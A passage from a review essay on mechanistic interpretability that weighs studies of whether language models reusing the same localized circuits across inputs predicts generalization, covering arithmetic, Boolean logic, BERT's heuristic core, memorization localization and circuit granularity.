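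Within a family, accuracy declines smoothly as the numbers get longer. Sun fitted exponential curves to two of the families and got an R² above 0.99, though each curve has three adjustable constants and only eight points to fit. Gemma-2-2B uses similar circuits to add two 2-digit numbers and two 8-digit numbers, but it gets the longer sums wrong more often. A shared circuit makes accuracy on one subtask easier to predict from accuracy on another, but it doesn't keep accuracy high.

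### When a different circuit is the right one

In Sun's second experiment, on Boolean expressions, a change of circuit did not always come with a drop in performance. In an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, extra parentheses don't change the answer. Yet phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used significantly different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40 percent when Sun added them. When an expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the order of evaluation and so the answer. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits, but its performance held steady.

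Sun concludes that more stability isn't always better, and that its value depends on what the task requires. That seems right, but it weakens stability as a predictor. Performance dropped in one case and held in the other, but the circuits differed in both, so the prediction had to come from knowing Boolean logic rather than from the circuits alone.

In a third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged statements about sports, such as "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" (false, because he is a soccer player). Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, raised both accuracy and circuit stability. But Sun split the statements into five groups at random, and acknowledges that the result therefore concerns how much the measured circuit varies from sample to sample, not whether the model treats different kinds of statement alike. Writing out the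 reasoning also makes the answer much longer, which might by itself make the measurements steadier.

The measure also favors models that run each procedure in a single place. If a model ran the same procedure in one place for short sums and in another for long ones, its soft circuits would differ and its stability would be low. Sun defends this on the grounds that duplicate mechanisms make the description of the model longer. But the measure gives such models lower scores by design, so it can't show whether they generalize as well as others.

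### The same sums in digits and in words

A model that can solve "44 + 22" should also be able to solve "forty-four plus twenty-two". *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same 2,000 problems, written in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The models came from six families and ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

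To find the circuit for each format, the researchers paired every problem with a version that had plus and minus swapped, such as 44 + 22 with 44 − 22. They then estimated how much each MLP neuron, at the last token of the prompt, contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the swapped one. The 1 percent of neurons that contributed most on the numeral problems formed the "numeric circuit". Because the method uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, it also works in formats where the model is mostly wrong.

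| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with numeric circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10, not significant) |

Overlap here is the number of neurons two circuits share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The English and numeric circuits have an overlap of 0.145, far above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random sets of this size. But only about a quarter of each circuit's neurons are also in the other.

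The correlations come from only 13 models, so they are imprecise. A standard 95 percent confidence interval around 0.75 runs from about 0.34 to 0.92. Even that range is calculated as if the models were independent, although four are Qwen-3 models of different sizes.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger pool of 48 image classifiers, comparing the circuits each network uses for the same class of object in different visual styles. A network scores high if its circuit for a class stays similar across styles while its circuits for different classes stay distinct. On one standard benchmark, the ranking of networks by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with their ranking by out-of-distribution accuracy, against 0.58 for CKA, a common way of comparing activations.

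Banerjee and colleagues also argue that perfect out-of-distribution accuracy requires preserved circuits, which is a version of the requirement claim. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that comparing activations can mislead, which relies on networks that compute the same function through different circuits, only some of which are preserved across styles. Two such networks are equally accurate on every input, even if only one preserves its circuits. They also assume a link between their score and accuracy below 100%, which they check empirically but do not prove.

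### Better at predicting failure

The most useful results from de Varda and colleagues are for individual problems. For each problem, they added up the contributions of the numeric circuit's neurons and called the total *loading*. Problems that a model solved tended to have higher loading than problems it got wrong. The relationship was significant in 12 of the 13 models for English, 11 for Spanish and 9 for Italian, with median correlations of 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29, respectively.

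In these models, using the numeric circuit on a word problem seems nearly necessary for success, but it is clearly not sufficient. A model that hardly uses the circuit on a problem almost always gets the answer wrong, while one that does use it is more likely to be right but still often fails.

The models' poor accuracy probably explains some of this asymmetry. Their median accuracy in Italian is 6.8 percent, so predicting failure is safe for almost any problem, which makes failure easier to predict than success. The result also doesn't show that a model needs its numeric circuit to add numbers written as words. Another model might have a second circuit for words that works well, though these 13 apparently have no good alternative.

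A follow-up test on Llama-3.1-8B shows that it matters which circuit a model reuses. The researchers identified one version of the numeric circuit from 1,600 problems the model had solved and another from 400 it had got wrong. Loading on the first version correlated with success on word problems at 0.30 to 0.38, while the correlations for the second were −0.05, 0.11 and 0.10. The second sample is smaller, so its results are noisier, but they suggest that reusing the neurons behind wrong answers brings no benefit. Circuits from any of the four formats predicted success in the others, as long as the model could solve most of the problems used to find them.

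On the same model, the researchers compared loading with simpler predictors. Two were probes, classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer would be correct. Loading did as well as or better than both, although it requires no labelled examples. The best of the simpler predictors was the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how uncertain the model is just before it answers. In English, loading accounted for 11.0 percent of the variance in correctness and entropy for 11.9 percent. Entropy accounted for much more than loading in Spanish (20.4 percent against 5.3) and Italian (11.1 against 6.0).

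So an easily computed measure of uncertainty that involves no circuit predicts success at least as well as loading. Loading still added predictive power in every language after controlling for the other predictors. De Varda and colleagues say that they have no theory of why loading predicts success, and that a shared set of neurons does not identify the procedure those neurons carry out.

### Checking what the mechanism computes

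A more demanding test checks whether the mechanism produces the right intermediate result. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common assumption that a model succeeds at a generalization task if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for that task. The paper then tests whether one can use a known mechanism to predict which answers will be right when the prompts change.

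In the name-completion task, for example, a key variable is whether the name to output comes first or second. The researchers search for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries this variable. They test candidate directions causally, by copying their contents from one prompt into another and checking whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Once they have located the variable, they use it in two ways.

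*Counterfactual simulation* copies the contents of those directions from a new prompt into several prompts that the model answers correctly. For example, if the new prompt calls for the second name, copying those contents into a prompt about Alice and Bob should make the model answer "Bob". The more reliably this copying produces the expected answers, the more likely the model's answer to the new prompt is correct.

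*Value probing* uses a classifier instead of transplants. The researchers train it on prompts the model gets right to distinguish "first" from "second" using only the located directions. They then apply the classifier to the new prompt and use its confidence as the score. The score should be low if the contents of those directions on the new prompt fall between the two values.

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks, and then altered the prompts in ways that leave the underlying task the same but lower the model's accuracy. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. Five of the ten altered conditions illustrate the results:

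| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before → after | Output confidence (best version) | Probe on last prompt token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the name; names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Is the price within a range?; new currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country; different sample entries | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
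| Multiple-choice exam; extra distracting option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Feign ignorance of Harry Potter; longer passages | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten conditions and improved the average AUC by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. Value probing took less compute but was erratic, reaching an AUC of 0.777 with the new currency symbol and only 0.611 with the Chinese names.

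The advantage was smaller on unaltered prompts. Confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation on the exam questions (0.810 against 0.785), perhaps because questions about law and algebra have little in common beyond their multiple-choice format. The researchers could specify only the part of the mechanism that the questions shared.

This is the best evidence so far that knowing about a localized mechanism helps to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. However, the mechanism's consistent location doesn't explain why the prediction works. Huang and colleagues found places in earlier layers that had a strong causal effect on the answer but predicted correctness poorly. They attribute this to the model computing those early values easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. So a mechanism can be localized, causal and active on every input without indicating whether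 the answer will be right. Their methods also require researchers to have already worked out the task's algorithm and located it in the model, so the study has no comparison with models whose computation is scattered.

### Weights that many inputs share

All of these methods begin with a chosen task. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead used the curvature of the loss to look for weights that matter across ordinary text. Curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights change slightly in a given direction. Beckmann and Queloz cite this experiment for their "motley mix".

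For one memorized passage, the loss curves sharply along some directions in weight space, so a small change to the weights in those directions ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature averages out to almost nothing over many inputs. Directions that many inputs use have moderate curvature for all of them, so their average stays higher. Average curvature therefore separates shared weights from weights that serve only a few inputs, without labels for which texts the model has memorized.

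The researchers removed the low-curvature directions from the MLP blocks of three layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. These are the shares of the original performance that remained:

| Kind of task | Performance retained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic-heavy maths | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
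| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Another experiment used an image classifier trained with random labels on a tenth of its training pictures. The classifier could only memorize those labels. After a similar edit, it reproduced 3.5 percent of the wrong labels, down from 81.6 percent, and its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. In that setting, the shared weights were the ones that generalized.

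The language model results fit the same pattern at the two extremes, but arithmetic doesn't fit neatly. On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as before, reached 20 + 80 + 160, and gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Addition has a general rule, yet the model's addition depended on weights that few other inputs use. Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations: the model may have memorized sums, or it may need narrow, specialized directions to calculate precisely. They caution that rarely used directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure" rather than memorization. Wide use across a model's inputs is therefore a poor test of whether a computation follows a general rule, since a rule for addition only has to be consistent across sums.

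The experiment is also much more relevant to reuse than to localization, since a direction in a weight matrix can involve every neuron in the block.

### A circuit that shrinks while accuracy stays flat

If a small, consistent circuit makes a model generalize, the model should do better on new inputs as the circuit shrinks. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracks one circuit through training in Pythia-1b and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet".

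Pythia-1b learned this within the first 2 percent of training. It got 99.0 percent of sentence pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8 percent at the end of training, step 143,000. Its circuit changed a great deal over the same period. Yao and colleagues counted the neurons at the subject's position needed to form a set that was at least 50 percent necessary and 50 percent sufficient. The count fell from 555 at step 2,000 to 21 at step 18,000, and ended at 31. Two attention heads in layer 15 carried most of the information to the verb early on, but a head in layer 13 later took over.

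The circuit was diffuse when accuracy was highest, and accuracy did not improve as the circuit shrank. However, the researchers tracked accuracy on only one type of sentence, so the later circuit may still be better on unfamiliar ones. Li and Subramani report a different trend in another small model, where reuse across inputs peaks early in pretraining and then declines.

In one Pythia-410m run, a sudden setback in training disrupted the mechanism, but the model kept getting agreement right using entirely different neurons at the subject's position. At step 50,000 its set contained 12 neurons, and the final set contained 30, none of which were among the original 12.

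For the final Pythia-1b model, Yao and colleagues built a very small circuit by hand, with 18 neurons and one attention head. To test it, they replaced its activity with activity from the same sentence with the opposite subject number ("key" for "keys"). A sufficiency of 100 percent would mean that this shifted the model's preference between the verbs as much as changing the subject itself. They found the circuit using sentences like the one about the cabinet, and then tried it elsewhere:

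| Sentences | Example | Model's preference for the right verb (log-probability difference) | Circuit's sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 6.49 | 78% |
| Natural text from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 4.29 | 82% |
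| New subject nouns | The lawyer near the doctors | 3.69 | 82% |
| Added adverb | The guard near the doctors often | 3.70 | 42% |

That is impressive for 18 neurons and one attention head, and the circuit also worked on sentence structures that were not used to find it. Other circuits transfer less well. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits from different versions of the same task share, on average, between 30 and 66 percent of their most important connections, and that some fail on the versions used to find the others.

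The exception was adding the adverb "often" before the verb, which halved the circuit's sufficiency but left the model's preference for the right verb just as strong. The model's ability extended further than the circuit did, so someone who judged the model by the circuit alone would have wrongly predicted that it would fail. The researchers suggest that the neurons near the output may be specific to predictions that come straight after a noun.

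### Difficulty, model quality and confidence

Reuse and success can be correlated without either causing the other. In an invented example, half of a set of problems are easy, and on these a model uses its usual circuit 80 percent of the time and is right 80 percent of the time. On the hard half, both figures are 20 percent. Within each half, using the circuit and being right are independent. Across the full set, the model is right on 68 percent of the problems where it uses the circuit and on 32 percent of the others. Using the circuit appears to double the chance of success, although it has no effect on any problem.

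Difficulty could explain much of the arithmetic evidence. De Varda and colleagues' problems vary in the number of digits and terms, and half require carrying, but their comparison of predictors did not adjust for any of these. Difficulty is less likely to explain Sun's results on swapped sums, because adding an 8-digit and a 2-digit number involves the same calculation in either order. Still, one order may be more common in the training data, and more training on that order could affect both the circuit and the accuracy.

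Differences in model quality can confound comparisons between models. A 32-billion-parameter model is probably better at Spanish than one with 0.6 billion, and may also have more unified circuits for unrelated reasons. The same concern applies to the 48 image classifiers, which range from simple MLPs to vision transformers. The item-level correlations avoid this confound because each one compares problems within a single model.

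Confidence is the easiest of the three to rule out as a complete explanation. Loading still predicted correctness after de Varda and colleagues controlled for entropy and another measure of confidence. Huang and colleagues tested a model on naming a city's country and varied the country from which the sample entries came. With Vietnamese cities, the model was 89 percent accurate, and confidence and counterfactual simulation predicted its errors about equally well, with AUCs of 0.933 and 0.932. With cities from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72 percent and the best AUC for confidence fell to 0.739, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931, so it detects more than the model's uncertainty.

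None of these experiments increases reuse while holding everything else fixed. De Varda and colleagues did intervene on the numeric circuit. They ran each model on the version of a problem with the opposite signs, gave the circuit's neurons their values from the original problem, and measured how far the model's preference returned to its original answer. The effect was generally larger on problems the model had solved, and the same test on random neurons predicted success much less well. Because the original answer could be wrong, the test shows that the circuit drives the model's answers but not that engaging it more strongly would correct the mistakes.

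Chain-of-thought prompting raises both stability and accuracy, but it also gives the model more steps to work with. Sun suggests training models to be more stable, which would allow a cleaner test. If these models did better on unfamiliar problems than otherwise identical ones, that would be reason to think that reusing the same circuit itself contributes to success.

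## Can a consistently localized mechanism fail to generalize?

Yes, a consistently localized mechanism can fail to generalize in at least two ways. A model can rely on the same few parts throughout a task even though those parts compute only a shortcut, and it can recite memorized text with the help of a single attention head. Both cases weaken the evidence, because they make it more likely that a model that doesn't generalize will still show a consistently localized mechanism. They don't refute the probability claim, which allows for exceptions.

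### The heuristic core

The best-documented shortcut of this kind is in BERT, a Google language model with 144 attention heads. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) trained it further on two tasks. The inference task is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, and the paraphrase task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

A model can get most ordinary examples right in both tasks with a heuristic: answer yes if the two sentences share most of their words. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore also used test sentences that other researchers had written to make this heuristic fail. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran".

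BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples levelled off early in training, but its accuracy on misleading ones began to rise only much later. This looks a lot like grokking, which Merrill and colleagues explained as a sparse, general subnetwork displacing a dense one. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to know if the same thing was happening in BERT.

A pruning algorithm searched for the subnetwork of a given size that best preserved the full model's predictions. It chose which heads and MLP blocks to keep and replaced the output of all the others with its average. The model's weights stayed fixed. The search ran with 12 random seeds at each of two sizes. It never removed an MLP block, so the subnetworks differ only in which heads they keep.

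With half of the components removed, all 12 subnetworks for the inference task came within 3 percentage points of the full model on ordinary examples. But their accuracy on the "if" sentences ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for the full model. They also did poorly on different kinds of sentences. The subnetwork that did best on the "if" sentences got only 19.5 percent of the sentences with swapped nouns right, while another got 41.4 percent of the swapped sentences but 18.0 percent of the "if" sentences.

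With 70 percent of the components removed, the subnetworks still got 74 to 76 percent of ordinary examples right. But nearly all of them failed completely on almost every type of misleading sentence, as if they were just applying the heuristic.

Nine heads appeared in all 24 of these subnetworks, including the ones that did not generalize at all. Bhaskar and colleagues call these heads the *heuristic core*. The overlap is too large to be a coincidence, since 12 random subnetworks of the smaller size would share about 0.00008 heads on average.

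This is only consistency across repeated analyses, because pruning measures a head's value over a whole dataset. But the heads also seem to have regular functions. Four of them attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, including for "doctor" and "president" when the nouns have swapped places. Others attend to the previous or next token, or to the marker that separates the two sentences.

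### Why removing the shortcut makes things worse

If these heads implement a bad heuristic, one might hope to improve the model by removing them. Bhaskar and colleagues tried this on the full model, and it mostly did the opposite:

| Heads removed | Ordinary examples | Swapped nouns | "If" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| One head outside the core (average) | 83.2% | 86.2% | 33.5% |
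| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |
| Three core heads from layers 2, 3 and 4 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |

Removing a single head in layer 4 hardly affects performance on ordinary examples but lowers performance on the swapped nouns by more than 41 points. Removing it along with two other core heads lowers performance by 83.1 points, more than the sum of their separate effects (75.8).

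The likely explanation is that the rest of the model depends on what these heads compute. To detect that the doctor and the president have changed roles, a model first has to match the two mentions of each noun. Word matching alone is a shortcut, but it is also a useful first step in a better procedure. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that heads outside the core build on its output. But the core head in layer 10 doesn't fit this explanation. Removing it raised accuracy on the "if" sentences by 8 points, so it may contribute little besides the shortcut.

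They also tracked the model's *effective size*, the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy on a given dataset is within 3 points of the full model's. As the model began to generalize, its effective size on the misleading sentences rose steeply, whereas it would have fallen if BERT had followed the pattern of Merrill and colleagues' parity networks. The same nine heads were already present just before the model began to generalize, so BERT appears to have kept its heuristic core and added heads that correct it.

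Effective size, measured on ordinary examples, stayed roughly flat throughout. A researcher who looked only at those examples would have found a mechanism of about the same size, with the same core heads, before and after the model learned to generalize. In this model, that finding was about equally likely with or without generalization, which is a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The result held in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, where the subnetworks shared 11 heads and effective size again rose with generalization. The pattern was less clear in GPT-2. On the "if" sentences, its smaller subnetworks did better on average than its larger ones (33.9 against 26.9 percent), perhaps because GPT-2 had also learned shortcuts for answering "no". These are all small models, and Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion parameters or more may generalize differently.

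### Memorized answers can be local too

The argument from economy expects stored answers to be scattered across a network. Research on image classifiers had already complicated this picture in 2023, when Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10 percent of the pictures in a training set random wrong labels, which the network could only memorize. The researchers then switched off the most important units for a given picture, one at a time, until the network changed its answer. (A unit here is a neuron or a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the picture.)

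Changing the answer for a mislabelled picture took 5.1 units on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Memorized answers were therefore more localized, per example, than answers that followed the general pattern. The units were spread over several layers, and no layer specialized in memorization.

Maini and colleagues could even choose where the network stored its memories. They reserved some units for general use and assigned others to individual training pictures, which they switched on only when that picture came up. After training, they turned off all the assigned units. Accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 99.3 to 3.1 percent, while accuracy on new pictures rose from 79.3 to 82.7 percent. How localized a computation is can thus depend on the training setup as well as on what the network learned.

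But localizing one memory doesn't show that a mechanism is consistent across inputs. If the model recalls each picture with a different set of five units, a researcher who studies many pictures will find a scattered mechanism. The inference from consistent localization to generalization would face a more serious problem if a model used the same small set of parts to recall many different memories.

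There is some evidence from language models that a consistently localized mechanism can fail to generalize. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) examined 442 passages that GPT-Neo 125M could continue word for word for 50 tokens. Memorization involved many layers and components, but one attention head in a low layer stood out. It attended mainly to rare, distinctive words, which could identify a passage. Fine-tuning only the 0.1 percent of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget passages at least as well as fine-tuning all of them, whereas fine-tuning a random 0.1 percent did not work.

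Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, tested whether localization methods can find a memory whose location is known. They planted a new sentence in a language model by training only a random 0.1 percent of the weight vectors in its MLP blocks. When selecting 0.5 percent of the neurons, the best method overall found 68 to 94 percent of those whose weights had been trained, depending on the model.

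They then applied the same method to text that Pythia-6.9B had memorized naturally. Removing 0.5 percent of the model's neurons lowered accuracy by 57.7 points on the target passage and by 14.7 points on other memorized passages. Removing random neurons had almost no effect on either. So the neurons they found were partly shared between memories. Natural memories have no known location to check against, so the usual workaround is to test one localization method by its agreement with another, which *LACUNA* (2026) describes as circular.

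In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tested 64 passages that Pythia models had memorized, half of them common in the training data and half rare. When they zeroed the weights of one first-layer attention head in Pythia-1B, the model could recite only six of the passages. A finer intervention, which zeroed as little as 0.002 percent of the model's internal weights, stopped the recitation completely and had only a modest effect on other text.

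A single head that nearly every recitation depends on is about as localized and consistent as a mechanism can be, yet the output it helps produce is rote. The head doesn't necessarily store the passages. Removing it also raised the model's loss on text it had not memorized, so it probably does something more general that recitation relies on. A model that looks up stored answers can use the same procedure for each one.

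Eichin and colleagues did not find such a head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more, and they suspect the mechanism in these larger models is more refined and has several copies. The evidence from image generators is also mixed. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that five or fewer neurons account for two-thirds of the images a model had memorized exactly. But *Finding DoRI* (2025) found that different prompts can trigger the same memorized image through quite different internal activity, and argues that the apparent localization is an illusion.

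### Rote answers that use the general circuit

Memorization and generalization may also share a circuit. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on two tasks and gave 5 percent of the training examples wrong answers. One task was adding four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires the model to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then recall Drew's crush.

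The addition model learned the rule first. By step 4,000 it gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had seen only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly while still adding new numbers correctly.

Even then, the model kept computing the correct sums. Du and colleagues decoded the residual stream partway through the network and found the correct first digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorized digit for about a tenth. One layer later, the memorized digit had replaced the correct one in almost every case.

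The circuits showed the same relationship. On both tasks, the circuit for correct answers to new problems overlapped heavily with the circuit for memorized answers, and was often a subset of it. To test whether memorization depends on the shared part, Du and colleagues removed the name of the intermediate person (Drew, in the example) from the residual stream. A model that had simply memorized an answer to the whole question would not use that name. But removing it substantially impaired the memorized answers, though less than it impaired correct answers to new questions.

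The addition model memorized answers by making small exceptions to its existing patterns. One neuron normally responded strongly when a sum fell between 7,000 and 9,000. After the model memorized 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028 (the correct answer is 7564), the neuron's activity for that sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Restoring the earlier activity in the MLP blocks largely removed the memorized answers but hardly changed performance on new sums.

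These models did learn a general rule and apply it to new problems, so they are not a counterexample in the way that BERT's shortcut is. But they show that researchers can't reliably infer a model's answer from the circuit it uses. A researcher who found the addition circuit active on 3536 + 4028 would be right to conclude that the model was adding, even though the model then outputs something other than the sum.

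It is also almost the reverse of what happened in BERT, where the heuristic was part of the mechanism that generalized. In both cases, the shared part seems to be whatever the model learned first, and later training built on it. Finding the same core on every input may be better evidence of the order in which the model learned than of whether the finished model follows a rule. Du and colleagues' main models had only four or eight layers, so it's unclear how far this extends to large pretrained models.

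### Does it help to test a wider range of inputs?

A defender of the inference could reply that these mechanisms are consistent only within the training distribution. Word matching causes errors on sentences outside that distribution, and a stored paragraph doesn't help the model continue a new one. On this view, researchers should measure consistency across out-of-distribution (or *shifted*) inputs before they take it as evidence of a general rule.

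The choice of inputs clearly matters, because the growth in BERT's effective size was obvious on misleading examples but not visible on ordinary ones. However, the misleading examples showed that the model needed more heads to generalize, rather than the same small set.

The reply also assumes that a shortcut will stop being consistent outside the training distribution, but there is no reason why it should. Suppose a model has a single important head, which measures the share of the second sentence's words that also appear in the first. If the share is above 80 percent, the model answers that the first sentence implies the second. In the example of the doctor and the president, the share is 100 percent, so the model wrongly answers yes, even though the head works as it does on every other input. The model applies the same rule to shifted inputs, but the rule no longer reliably gives the right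 answer.

In fact, all four combinations of consistency and accuracy occur on altered inputs:

| | Mostly right | Often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar parts at work** | Pythia-1b's subject–verb agreement circuit on new sentence structures | Gemma-2-2B's addition circuit on longer sums |
| **Different parts at work** | phi-1.5 on expressions with "and", after parentheses are added | phi-1.5 on expressions with only "not", after parentheses are added |

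Choosing which shift to test is also difficult. Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated their 12 RoBERTa subnetworks on sentences from genres that were absent from the training data. Accuracy ranged from 84.1 to 85.7 percent, almost the same as on familiar genres. On sentences with swapped nouns, it ranged from 46.0 to 87.0 percent. Although the genres were new, shared words apparently predicted the right answer as well as they did in familiar ones. Researchers need some idea of what the heuristic might be before they can find a shift where it and the rule give different answers.

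The defender could also require that the same parts produce the *right* answers on shifted inputs. This excludes the word-counting head, but only by making successful generalization part of the definition of consistency. Anyone could check whether the model's answers are right without locating a mechanism.

For localization to add anything, it has to predict success beyond the inputs already tested. If A means that a model is accurate on one set of shifted inputs, and C means that it uses the same parts on them as on familiar inputs, the claim that needs testing is

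$$P(G \mid A, C) > P(G \mid A, \text{not } C)$$

Among models that do equally well on one shifted test, those that reuse their parts may do better on the next one. This claim is distinct from generalization itself. Neither Bhaskar and colleagues nor Du and colleagues make this comparison, and BERT gives some reason for doubt, since it improved by using extra heads for the difficult cases.

A weaker version of the reply, that measuring consistency can help predict mistakes, is easier to defend. Researchers can measure whether a model uses its usual circuit on new inputs even when they don't know the right answers, as de Varda and colleagues did with arithmetic in words. How much this helps depends on why models fail. If a model has memorized separate answers, new inputs will probably disrupt the process it uses on familiar ones, and a test of consistency may well detect this. If it follows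 a shortcut that it can apply just as easily to the new inputs, the same parts will be active and the test won't help predict the mistakes.

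## Is the localization in the model or in the method?

A report that a model uses "the same parts" on every input depends on how large the researcher defines a part to be and which procedure they use to select the parts. If the parts are large, a varied computation can look consistent. A noisy search can also make a single computation look like several.

### Large parts and small parts

Li and Subramani measured consistency in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, name completion, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions.

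They define reuse as the share of an example's circuit (its top 10 percent of units) that recurs in at least half of the examples. Median reuse was 88.6 percent for attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9 percent for neurons.

Part of this difference is arithmetic. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10 percent is 24 components. On addition, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. If the 24 blocks for each example were picked at random from the 26, every block would appear in about 92 percent of the circuits, the task circuit would include all 26, and reuse would be 100 percent. We can therefore learn almost nothing about how this model adds from high reuse at the coarse grain.

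Gemma is the extreme case because the discovery method picked hardly any of its heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, too, all 28 MLP blocks were among the 70 components selected for addition, so 40 percent of each circuit was bound to recur.

Neurons have no such floor, because if each example drew a random tenth of the model's neurons, almost none would appear in half of the circuits. The 3.9 percent is therefore well above chance, though still tiny. The neuron circuits also leave out attention heads, so grain isn't the only difference. Reuse also depends on the threshold. At the coarse grain, average reuse fell to 38.5 percent when a component had to appear in every example's circuit instead of half of them.

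A general rule applied to different contents may well use different neurons each time, so we can't take the neuron figure as the true one and conclude that these models have no general procedure. Li and Subramani found an example when they repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features, which are learned units meant to correspond to single concepts. In name completion, 256 features appeared in at least half of the circuits. Ablating all of them left accuracy at 100 percent, but ablating each example's own top features cut the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 160,000.

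They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from example to example. So what recurs at this grain is what the prompts have in common, and the part that solves the task is the part that varies. A description in terms of heads might still capture a single rule that works on "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another. (Whether any grain is the right one for calling two mechanisms the same is an old question about multiple realizability.)

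### Necessary for this task, or for every task?

Li and Subramani also tested whether the recurring parts matter. Their necessity score compares the circuit with a matched random set:

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without a random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model scores 90 percent intact, 80 percent without the random set and 35 percent without the circuit, the necessity is (80 − 35)/90 = 0.5. On Boolean logic, reuse was high but necessity was low, so parts can recur on every input without contributing much to performance.

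A component can also be necessary for a task because it is necessary for everything. To test for this, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and measured the damage to all six tasks. The *specificity gap* for a task is the drop in its accuracy when they ablated its circuit, minus the average drop when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits. They ran everything with two discovery methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate a component's importance from gradients instead of ablating components one by one.

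| Units and method | Reuse across inputs (median) | Necessity (mean) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

At the coarse grain, ablating another task's circuit does about as much damage as ablating the task's own, because the circuits are largely the same. Under EAP-IG, the circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). In the Gemma 2 models, Boolean logic and name completion even received identical circuits. Finding the same circuit for both tasks can't be evidence that the model has a rule for either one.

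Some of the shared parts do look general-purpose. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and the other three were attention heads. One head sent 76 percent of its attention to the beginning-of-text marker, which contains no information about the task. Another attended to the parts of the prompt that mattered for the task: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in name completion.

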